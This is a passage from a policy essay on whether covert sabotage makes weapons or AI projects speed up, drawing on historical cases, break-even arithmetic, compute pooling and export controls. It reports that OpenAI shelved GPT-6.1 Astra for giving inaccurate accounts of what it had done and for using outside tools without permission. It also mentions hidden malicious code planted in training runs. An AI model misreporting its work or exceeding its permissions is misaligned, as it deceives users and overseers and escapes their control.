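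In *Revisiting Osirak*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack had mixed effects. It led Iraq to start a covert weapons program, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. She concluded that Iraq nonetheless stood on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade later, and that such attacks can increase the long-term risk. Her Belfer Center policy brief of the same year, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, says that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how rather than to make plutonium for a bomb. Fields reports that she interviewed several of the scientists and described Iraq's earlier efforts as "both directionless and disorganized".

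The bombing can't have delayed a weapons program if Iraq had none in 1981, but whether it had one depends partly on the definition. Iraq had wanted a bomb for years, and in 1975 Saddam publicly called the purchase of the reactor a first step toward an Arab atomic weapon. The witnesses also have interests. Scientists who built the secret program look better if it was a response to Israeli aggression, while Hamza, who defected to the United States, gained attention by describing a determined bomb project dating to the early 1970s.

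Braut-Hegghammer seems right that the attack made Iraq more committed. Jafar's release, the new organization and the formal decision to enrich all followed within about six months, and it is hard to find another reason for the timing. It is much harder to say whether the attack also brought Iraq closer to a bomb, because Iraq spent the program's first six years mostly on methods that worked badly, and it might have started a secret program during the war with Iran anyway.

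None of this is evidence that *covert* sabotage makes a target speed up. After the explosion in France and the killing in Paris, Iraq kept the same reactor, site and supplier. It released Jafar, hid its work and spread it out only after an open attack destroyed the reactor and publicly humiliated Saddam. Iraq may have learned from the covert attacks not to rely on foreign parts, which would help explain why it chose machines it could build at home. But it would have learned the same thing from France's reluctance to rebuild the reactor.

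### Norway, Egypt, Syria and North Korea

Germany's wartime nuclear program needed heavy water, a rare form of water that slows neutrons in a reactor, and got nearly all of it from the Vemork plant in occupied Norway. British commandos failed to reach the plant in 1942. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got in and blew up the equipment that concentrated the heavy water. They left a British-issued gun behind so that the Germans would blame soldiers and not local people. The Germans restored production within months and strengthened the guard so much that the Allies doubted another raid could succeed, so the Allies bombed the plant openly in November. The bombing set production back a few more months, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The Germans then gave up on Vemork and tried to take the remaining heavy water to Germany, but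 in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

At Vemork, better defenses against saboteurs led the Allies to bomb the plant, which is the danger that *Against racing to AGI* describes. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, so bombing carried little extra risk. The sabotage also probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Germany had decided in 1942 not to attempt a large atomic bomb project, and a steady supply of heavy water probably would not have changed that.

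Egypt's rocket program depended on German engineers, some of whom had worked on Hitler's missiles. In July 1962 Egypt fired several rockets that it said could reach Israel. In September Heinz Krug, a supplier to the program, vanished in Munich, and Israeli agents probably killed him. In November a parcel bomb maimed a leading engineer's secretary, and another parcel bomb killed five Egyptians at a rocket factory. The following February a gunman shot at a guidance expert and missed. In March 1963 Swiss police arrested two Israeli agents for threatening another engineer's daughter, and the scandal helped end the career of the Mossad's chief, Isser Harel.

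Egypt didn't stop, but it had few ways of speeding up. It never solved guidance, and it was paying for a war in Yemen. Under Israeli pressure, West Germany offered the engineers jobs at home, and most had left within a few years. Fear made those offers more attractive, but no one can say how many engineers would have stayed if they hadn't been afraid.

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Syria could hardly mistake the air raid for an accident, but Israel did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor and bulldozed the site, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more. It is not known to have built another reactor. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and headed Israeli military intelligence in 2007, later claimed that neither Iraq nor Syria ever fully resumed its program,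 according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. He seems to be right about Syria, but the claim is misleading about Iraq, which began a larger program instead of resuming the old one.

Israel's silence probably helped. Because Israel had not claimed the attack and President Bashar al-Assad denied that the reactor existed, he did not have to retaliate, and rebuilding it would have exposed his denial as false. But Syria had other reasons to stop, since it relied on North Korea for the technology and fell into civil war in 2011.

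It is not certain that North Korea's missile program was sabotaged. Seven of the country's eight Musudan missile launches in 2016 failed. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests three years earlier. Some attributed the failures to this order, but the newspaper could not establish how much the attacks had achieved.

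Bad engineering could easily have produced the same record. If a missile has a 50 percent chance of working, eight launches will yield at most one success only about 4 percent of the time, which would look suspicious. If the chance is 20 percent, the same result is about as likely as not. The Musudan had a complicated engine that North Korea had hardly tested in flight, and engineers who launch again after two weeks have little time to find out what went wrong. North Korea then dropped the missile and in 2017 flew several others with a different engine, including its first intercontinental ones. It had been testing a more powerful engine on the ground since at least September 2016, before the last Musudan failures, so the switch is weak evidence of acceleration after sabotage.

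| Case | Character of the attack | Damage | Response | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1979–80 | Covert: explosives and killings | Cracked reactor core; at least one scientist dead | Took the damaged core and carried on | Iran's revolution may explain the reported order to build a bomb |
| Iraq, 1981 | Open air raid | Reactor destroyed | Secret enrichment, dispersal, more staff and money | War with Iran; an older wish for a bomb |
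| Norway, 1943–44 | Commando raid, open bombing, then a bomb on a ferry | Months of lost production; most of the remaining heavy water | Repair and hardening, then an attempt to move | Germany gave the project low priority and was losing the war |
| Egypt, 1962–63 | Covert: parcel bombs, shooting and threats, exposed in 1963 | Several people dead; engineers afraid | Carried on, then lost its engineers | Guidance problems, the war in Yemen, West German job offers |
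| Syria, 2007 | Air raid that Israel did not admit until 2018 | Reactor destroyed | Razed the site; not known to have rebuilt | Reliance on North Korea; civil war from 2011 |
| North Korea, 2016 | Alleged covert cyberattacks | Seven failed launches out of eight | Switched to missiles with another engine | Ordinary failures; the new engine was already under development |

Iraq after 1981 is the only one of these cases in which an attack probably caused a clear increase in ambition, and that attack was overt. Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment in 2021 therefore looks unusual for a response to covert sabotage.

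### Studies of many attacks

The main systematic studies of such attacks are by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps. Their first, *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, used a new data set of every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states attack when they think the other state might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation does not seem to deter them.

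In a second study, they examined the effects of 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007. The peacetime attacks modestly delayed the target's program. Wartime attacks had less effect, because bombers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), which summarizes both studies, adds that attacks work better when the target has concentrated its facilities in one place, depends on foreign suppliers who may withdraw, and lacks its own experts.

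By their count, however, only two of the attacks happened in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria. So the finding of a modest delay relies on Iraq, which is a disputed case, and Syria, which soon collapsed into civil war. Their definition also covers only the use of force against facilities, and they must have left out the explosion at La Seyne-sur-Mer, since they count just one peacetime attack on Iraq's program. Their results therefore provide little evidence about covert sabotage.

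Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear program is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and give up, while one that can already produce its own nuclear material, such as Iran, may decide to build a weapon sooner. A state partway to that capability could respond either way. She presents this as a hypothesis and had open attacks in mind, but it fits Syria, and Iran's behavior in 2021, reasonably well.

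### What let some targets speed up

Domestic expertise seems to matter most. Iraq could build a new program around Jafar and his colleagues, while Egypt lost most of its ability to develop rockets when a small group of foreigners went home. Syria may never have had enough people to build a reactor without North Korea. An attack on staff is therefore most damaging when a program has few staff and cannot train more.

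Money is also necessary, but it is not always enough. Iraq could pay for several enrichment methods while fighting Iran, but it could not buy another reactor. A target's response depends partly on whether it can replace the damaged parts. The Germans in Norway replaced their broken equipment and carried on, as Iran did with its centrifuges. Iraq could not replace Osirak, so it had to either give up or start a different program. The program it started was more dangerous and much harder to monitor.

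Political commitment decides whether a government uses the resources it has. Iraq had unused capacity in 1981 because its best physicist was in prison, and the president could order his release. Germany had excellent physicists but never made the bomb a priority, and the sabotage at Vemork did not change that. Commitment is hard to measure separately because historians tend to infer it from the response it is meant to explain.

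Fear of another attack can lead a government to accelerate its nuclear program or discourage it from rebuilding. Saddam concluded that he needed a bomb to deter Israel. Assad, also facing Israel, apparently concluded that a second reactor would be destroyed too. One difference is that Iraq had a method it could hide in ordinary-looking buildings, while another reactor would have been much harder to conceal. Fear probably leads a target to accelerate only when it sees a way to continue that the attacker is unlikely to find or destroy.

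### Attacks missing from the record

Historians can study only the sabotage that somebody discovered, so they miss any that passed for bad luck. Suppose states carry out 20 acts of sabotage and the targets discover eight. If only four acts, all among those eight, make the target speed up, historians would conclude that half of all sabotage leads to acceleration, when the true share is one in five. Stuxnet nearly went undiscovered and came to light only through a coding error.

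This bias probably makes covert sabotage look more provocative and less effective than it is. But some errors have the opposite effect, because intelligence services have reasons to publicize their successes and keep quiet about their failures. They may also let people credit them with accidents, as possibly happened with North Korea's missiles.

The targets are also an unrepresentative sample of weapons programs. According to Fuhrmann, every state whose facilities were attacked before it had nuclear weapons was undemocratic, although democracies such as Australia, France and India also built or considered a bomb. The record therefore provides almost no evidence of how an elected government would respond.

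Attackers also prefer to act when a program is about to advance. Israel bombed Osirak weeks before it expected the reactor to receive fuel, and saboteurs cut the power at Natanz in 2021 the morning after Iran started new centrifuges. Such a program would probably have grown in the following months even without an attack.

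## Whether a sabotaged AI project would speed up

Iran could raise its enrichment level within days of the April 2021 attack because it already had the machines and the uranium and needed only permission to use them. A sabotaged AI project could speed up in the same way if it had spare capacity. Whether that would hurt the saboteur depends on how much faster the project would have to work to make up the lost time.

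### The break-even pace

Turned around, the earlier break-even calculation gives the pace that a target needs. A project with *W* months of work left loses *d* months and then works at *g* times its old pace, so that *g* = 1.2 means 20 percent faster. It finishes after *d* + *W*/*g* months, so the attack brings the finish forward only if

*g* > *W*/(*W* − *d*).

If sabotage delays a project by six months when it has 24 months of work left, the project would have to do that work in 18 months to finish on its original date. That requires working a third faster (24/18, or about 1.33 times the original pace).

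| Work left at the time of the attack | Threshold for a 1-month delay | Threshold for a 3-month delay | Threshold for a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.20 | 2.00 | No pace is enough |
| 12 months | 1.09 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 24 months | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| 36 months | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

Late attacks are the hardest to make up for, because little time remains to catch up. A developer can make up a small delay by speeding up only slightly. In the earlier example of quiet corruption, the developer lost 17 days. With two years of work left, it could recover them by working 2.4 percent faster.

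The attacker can lose out even if the project stays below the threshold. At *g* = 1.2, the project in the example finishes after 26 months, a net delay of two months. But the attack also leads the target to harden its defenses. Suppose this cuts the chance of success from 60 to 20 percent for two later attempts, each of which would delay the project by six months if it succeeded. The expected delay from those attempts then falls from 7.2 months to 2.4, so the attacker loses 4.8 months of delay to gain two. On these figures, the first attack helps the attacker only if the project speeds up by less than about 5 percent.

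This calculation somewhat understates the case for attacking now, because the first of the later attempts would also have alerted the target. If the second attempt's chance of success then fell to 20 percent, waiting would have been worth 4.8 months, not 7.2, and attacking now gives up 2.4 months, only slightly more than it gains. The attacker can surprise the target only once, so it has to choose when. The target may also harden without any attack, as the fictional China does in *AI 2027*. If that alone would have lowered the chance of success to 30 percent for both later attempts, attacking now gives up just 1.2 months, which is less than it gains.

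The formula assumes that the project has a definite finish, that both sides know how far off it is, and that the pace is constant. It ignores the case where the target mistakes sabotage for a bug and neither speeds up nor hardens, so the attacker keeps the whole delay. It also omits retaliation, the attacker's loss of visibility, the safety of the finished model, and the attacker's own project. A state that is six months behind may care more about closing the gap than about when its rival finishes. The value of *g* has to include any slowdown from added security. If new security rules slow the work by a tenth, a 20 percent increase in pace shrinks to 8 percent.

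### Why a company in a race may have little slack

AI companies already compete hard with one another. Google, Microsoft and others are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. A company that might lose its customers to a competitor within months probably has little room to speed up in response to a foreign threat, and its engineers are delayed more often by a lack of chips than by waiting for permission.

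Spending more does not quickly relieve that shortage. Few companies can make the most advanced chips or the memory that goes with them, buyers order far ahead, and a new factory takes years to build. Yandex may need up to six months to replace its lost equipment, and it is a small buyer compared with frontier developers.

Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold difference in compute is worth the same amount of time, losing half its chips would set a developer back about four to seven months. This conversion is crude because it is based on a comparison of two countries, not on a developer that suddenly lost machines. Still, it suggests that even a very large covert attack would cause a delay close to the six months in the example.

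Here too, planned growth can look like acceleration. Suppose a developer's stock of chips doubles every year and saboteurs destroy half of it. If deliveries continue on schedule, the stock returns to its original size after seven months, and after two years it is only an eighth smaller than it would have been without the attack. An outside analyst would see the stock grow sevenfold in the two years after the attack, even though the developer had ordered no chips beyond its original plan.

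Some sabotage would do harm that more chips cannot repair. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely announce that it had. The United States might then no longer trust its own models for military work. A false announcement takes almost no effort to make and could take the target months to disprove, but the saboteur gives up deniability by making it.

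### Where extra speed could come from

A government has ways to speed up an AI project that a company lacks. Delaney expects the American government to take a more active role if China attacks American AI projects. The government could pay for chips that a company cannot afford, put the company ahead of other buyers, and speed up permits for power lines. It could also order other firms to hand over computing time, which would be quicker than building new capacity.

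Suppose the leading developer has a quarter of its country's AI chips. Saboteurs destroy half of them, and the government responds by giving it half of everyone else's. The developer now has 50 percent of the original total (12.5 plus 37.5), twice as many chips as before the attack. Its research would speed up by less than that, because researchers have to design the experiments and often need one result before they can plan the next. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, doubling the chips gives *g* = 1.41, which is above the threshold of 1.33. If returns diminish faster and pace rises with the 0.3 power, *g* is 1.23 and the attacker still gains time. Nobody knows the exponent well enough to say which side of the threshold a real project would fall on.

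Pooling chips also takes time. The other firms may use different chips and software, and their data centers may be far apart. Their owners would object, and so would customers who lost service. The country would still have fewer chips than before, and its other developers would slow down. That might satisfy an attacker who wanted to weaken a rival's economy, but MAIM is meant to stop the leading project, and pooling helps that project at the expense of the rest.

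A developer can also shift its own chips from serving customers to research. If 40 percent of its chips serve customers, moving all of those to research would increase research compute by two-thirds and, by the square-root rule, raise the pace to about 1.29 times what it was. But revenue from customers pays for the next generation of chips, so a private company could not do this for long unless the state replaced that revenue.

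Like Iraq's response to the 1981 bombing, these measures depend on a committed government and on expertise that is already there.

### The model that OpenAI held back

A developer can also save time by cutting safety testing, which doesn't require more chips. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without human help, but less honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

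Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It shows that a company can decide not to sell a more capable model that is ready, even in the middle of a race. OpenAI had made recent progress, having launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). If a foreign attack had just destroyed its lead, the government might have pressed OpenAI to use the model anyway.

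OpenAI's decision to shelve a model is good evidence that developers hold models back, but weaker evidence that they would speed up much if they stopped doing so. A company could refuse to release a model and still use it to write code for the next one, in which case shelving it would not slow research. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted its development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). That suggests some restraint on internal use too, though it doesn't show how much. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for caution, because a model that misleads paying customers is bad for business.

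In a hypothetical schedule, each new model takes six months, including one month when safety testing and repairs hold up the next model. Dropping that month would raise the pace to 6/5, or 1.2 times, the original. The real gain is probably smaller, because some testing can run alongside other work. A 1.2-fold speedup alone would not make up a six-month delay with two years left, but combined with pooled chips it could.

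For an attacker who fears that a rival will lose control of its AI, this is the worst kind of acceleration. The sabotage delays the rival by a few months, and the rival then builds the same system with fewer checks. Skipping checks may not even save much time, because a team that relies on a model that lies about its work may spend weeks following up experiments the model never ran.

Sabotage also gives a developer a reason to test more. Once engineers have found tampering in one training run, they have to check whether someone has put hidden instructions into the finished model, and some of the tests that reveal deception may also help to find those instructions. So the engineers might want longer testing while the politicians want a result sooner. Which side would win probably depends on how far behind the government thinks it has fallen.

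### When AI does much of the research

The calculation so far has assumed that the project would have kept a steady pace without the attack, which is no longer a safe assumption. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on how much AI is speeding up a frontier developer's own research. Staff from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for eleven weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

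METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

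Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. Results on tasks with clear answers may also exaggerate progress on messier work. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

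If the central estimate is right, six months of Anthropic's work now achieves what took more than eleven months in the earlier period. A trailing rival therefore has more to gain from a delay of the same length, because the capability gap would otherwise widen faster.

Acceleration of this kind also makes lost time harder to recover. Suppose the project has 24 months of work left at today's pace, but that pace doubles every 12 months as its models improve. Without an attack, it finishes in about 15 months. If saboteurs halt the project for six months, its models stop improving too, and it has to do 15 months' work in nine to finish on time. The threshold rises from 1.33 to about 1.66. A project that already relies on AI for its research would need a very large response to finish sooner than it would have without the attack.

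AI-driven research may also be more vulnerable to attacks that disable its chips. Human researchers can still read, argue and plan the next experiment when the chips fail, but if AI systems do most of the research, they run on the same chips as the experiments, so losing the chips stops both. But AI systems can also search millions of lines of code for tampering far faster than people can. That might shorten the investigation after a software attack from weeks to days, though it would do little to speed up the replacement of a burned electrical transformer.

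All of this makes the period just before AI takes over the research an attractive time to attack, but attackers may not recognize when they are in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If evaluators with access to private data can say no more than "plausible", a foreign intelligence service will have trouble estimating how many months of work remain. An attacker that thinks 24 months remain when only 12 do will underestimate the value of a delay and overestimate the time it has for a second attempt.

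A delay of a few months may matter less if superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects it to emerge from many small steps, unevenly across fields, and thinks many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. If so, no single delay would be decisive, and neither side would have much reason to panic over one. METR's results mostly concern well-specified tasks, so they are compatible with uneven progress. They fit less well with slow progress, because METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

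### Chip export controls as a partial test

No government is known to have sabotaged a frontier AI project, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The controls show how developers respond when a foreign state deliberately obstructs them, but they are only a partial test of how developers would respond to covert sabotage. Washington announces the rules, so Chinese companies know who is responsible and could stock up on chips before the rules tightened. The controls also don't destroy anything or give companies a reason to look for a saboteur among their engineers.

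Much of the evidence suggests that denial slowed Chinese AI developers. The tenfold gap in compute is the clearest sign, although American companies' enormous spending accounts for part of it. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a new model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while American rivals could devote huge amounts to research. A developer in that position has no spare chips to move into research in response to a shortage.

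The controls also seem to have made Chinese developers more resourceful. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips to comply with the original rules. Its engineers dedicated 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to managing communication, and did much of the arithmetic at lower precision to save time and memory. Wildeford and Delaney put China only about six months behind the United States in 2025, a much smaller lag than a tenfold gap in compute would suggest. But methods spread quickly between the two countries, and smugglers were supplying restricted chips, so DeepSeek's ingenuity is only part of the explanation. American developers also look for ways to save compute, even though no one is denying them chips.

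The Chinese state instead sped up its effort to make its own chips. It had set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls, so the controls hastened a program that already existed, much as the Natanz attack brought forward a step Iran had prepared. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to lose sales, which gave him a reason to criticize the controls, but a guaranteed market at home surely did help those competitors. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released an image model that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei hardware.

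China also turned down some of the chips the United States was willing to sell. In July 2025 Washington said it would again allow sales of the H20, another Nvidia chip designed for China. Within weeks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors", hidden features that might let outsiders track or disable the chips. Nvidia denied that there were any. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in January 2026 they reportedly told customs agents not to admit the more powerful H200. Fear of tampering can make a state deny its own researchers equipment even when no one has sabotaged it, though in this case the security concern may have been partly a pretext, since protecting domestic chipmakers was an obvious motive. Either way, Chinese AI developers had fewer chips than they might have had.

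The speed-up was mostly in chipmaking, where the government could spend more, and much less in AI development. This matters to a saboteur who wants only a short delay, because a factory that takes five years to build will not help a rival finish a project with two years of work left, though it will make the rival harder to obstruct in the next decade.

### Companies, state projects and treaty parties

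A sabotaged company has few spare resources with which to speed up, but its government may have many. Acceleration depends largely on whether the government finds out and decides to help. The company may keep quiet because news of sabotage would worry customers and investors, and it may not be sure that anything happened. In that case no one pools chips or sends money, and the pace hardly changes. An open attack is more likely to cause a political shock that makes the government step in. Covert sabotage of a private company therefore seems less likely to cause acceleration than a missile strike that did the same damage, at least until the sabotage becomes public.

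A state project has probably used up this kind of slack already, since it has first claim on chips, money and electricity. It can still cut safety testing, with no paying customers to object. Its managers may also hide a failure from their superiors or blame it on subordinates, as Iranian officials did when Stuxnet was breaking their centrifuges. If a first attack turns a company into a state project, a second attack should therefore speed it up less than the first did.

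A state that is keeping to a treaty has the most room to speed up, because the treaty is holding it back. Suppose an agreement limits a state's AI project to half the pace it could manage, and 24 months of work remain at that pace. If sabotage leads the state to leave the agreement and work at full pace, the remaining work will take 12 months, so the attack gains time only if it sets the project back by more than 12 months. The closest parallel is Iran before April 2021, when it was still keeping to some of the limits in the 2015 nuclear deal.

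The state might stay in the treaty anyway, because leaving would free its rivals from the treaty's limits too. It might also accept sabotage of a secret project that broke the rules, since complaining would mean admitting the project existed. Syria did roughly this in 2007. Sabotage of a project that obeys the rules is far more dangerous, because the target learns that complying doesn't keep it safe.

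The attacker's own conduct matters for all three. Delaney thinks that if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, the United States would probably escalate. If China also offered to limit its own development, the United States could more easily accept a mutual slowdown. A covert saboteur can hardly make that offer without admitting the attack.

### Would the threat restrain or provoke?

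Rehman and two colleagues at RAND argued in March 2025 that the threat of sabotage would not reliably restrain a determined state and could make a crisis much more dangerous. Mazarr, one of the three, has since restated the argument. The United States and China would watch each other's projects with near-paranoid intensity, and either might attack by mistake because no one could tell when the decisive moment had come. The three called this "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

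Mazarr also argues that the threat could make a state hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. Leaders who believe this have an incentive to speed up even before any attack takes place.

Part of the RAND critique applies only to open attacks. Mazarr doubts that either country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, but a saboteur who corrupts one training run doesn't need to destroy them. However, covert sabotage strengthens the critique's objection that halting harms a state about as much as being attacked. A covert attack that causes a six-month delay does much less harm than halting, so a rational target would rather accept the delay and carry on.

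Hendrycks and Khoja blame such dangers on the race itself and answer that sabotage is self-defense against an aggressive bid for dominance. They add that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They don't believe a state would race on at all costs if it expected a strong response, and they suggest that a state that wants to continue could compromise by avoiding fully autonomous AI research.

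METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much that compromise might slow a developer. If AI accounts for 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up, the company would work at about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI's help, compared with 1.9 times with it. Work that takes 24 months with that help would take almost 39 without it, a longer delay than two successful six-month attacks would cause together. Hendrycks and Khoja would allow the AI-assisted research that developers do now and forbid only fully autonomous research, but that could help a developer even more. A state would have a reason to observe that limit only if it expected repeated sabotage.

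Hendrycks and Khoja recommend repeated sabotage that grows more severe at each step. But each covert attack alerts the target and makes the next less likely to work, so an attacker who wants to escalate may soon have to attack openly. The RAND researchers' warnings about war would then fully apply.

Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would take action that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25 percent chance that all three would happen. The figures are one researcher's judgment, and his list of possible actions includes missiles and nuclear explosions, so the chance for covert sabotage alone must be lower.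 The United States could also refuse to back down without speeding up.

Delaney also points out that the American government might disguise a retreat by saying it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra would make such a claim believable, and covert sabotage would make the retreat even easier to disguise, because the public might not know about the attack. This secrecy favors restraint only if the target's leaders want a way out, and Delaney acknowledges that those who see any concession as weakness might prevail.

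Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its projects in case the promise fails. He does not expect promises alone to overcome the distrust between the two countries. A promise not to commit deniable sabotage is especially hard to verify because large training runs already fail every few hours. A suspicious government could mistake a run of ordinary breakdowns for proof that its rival had broken the promise.
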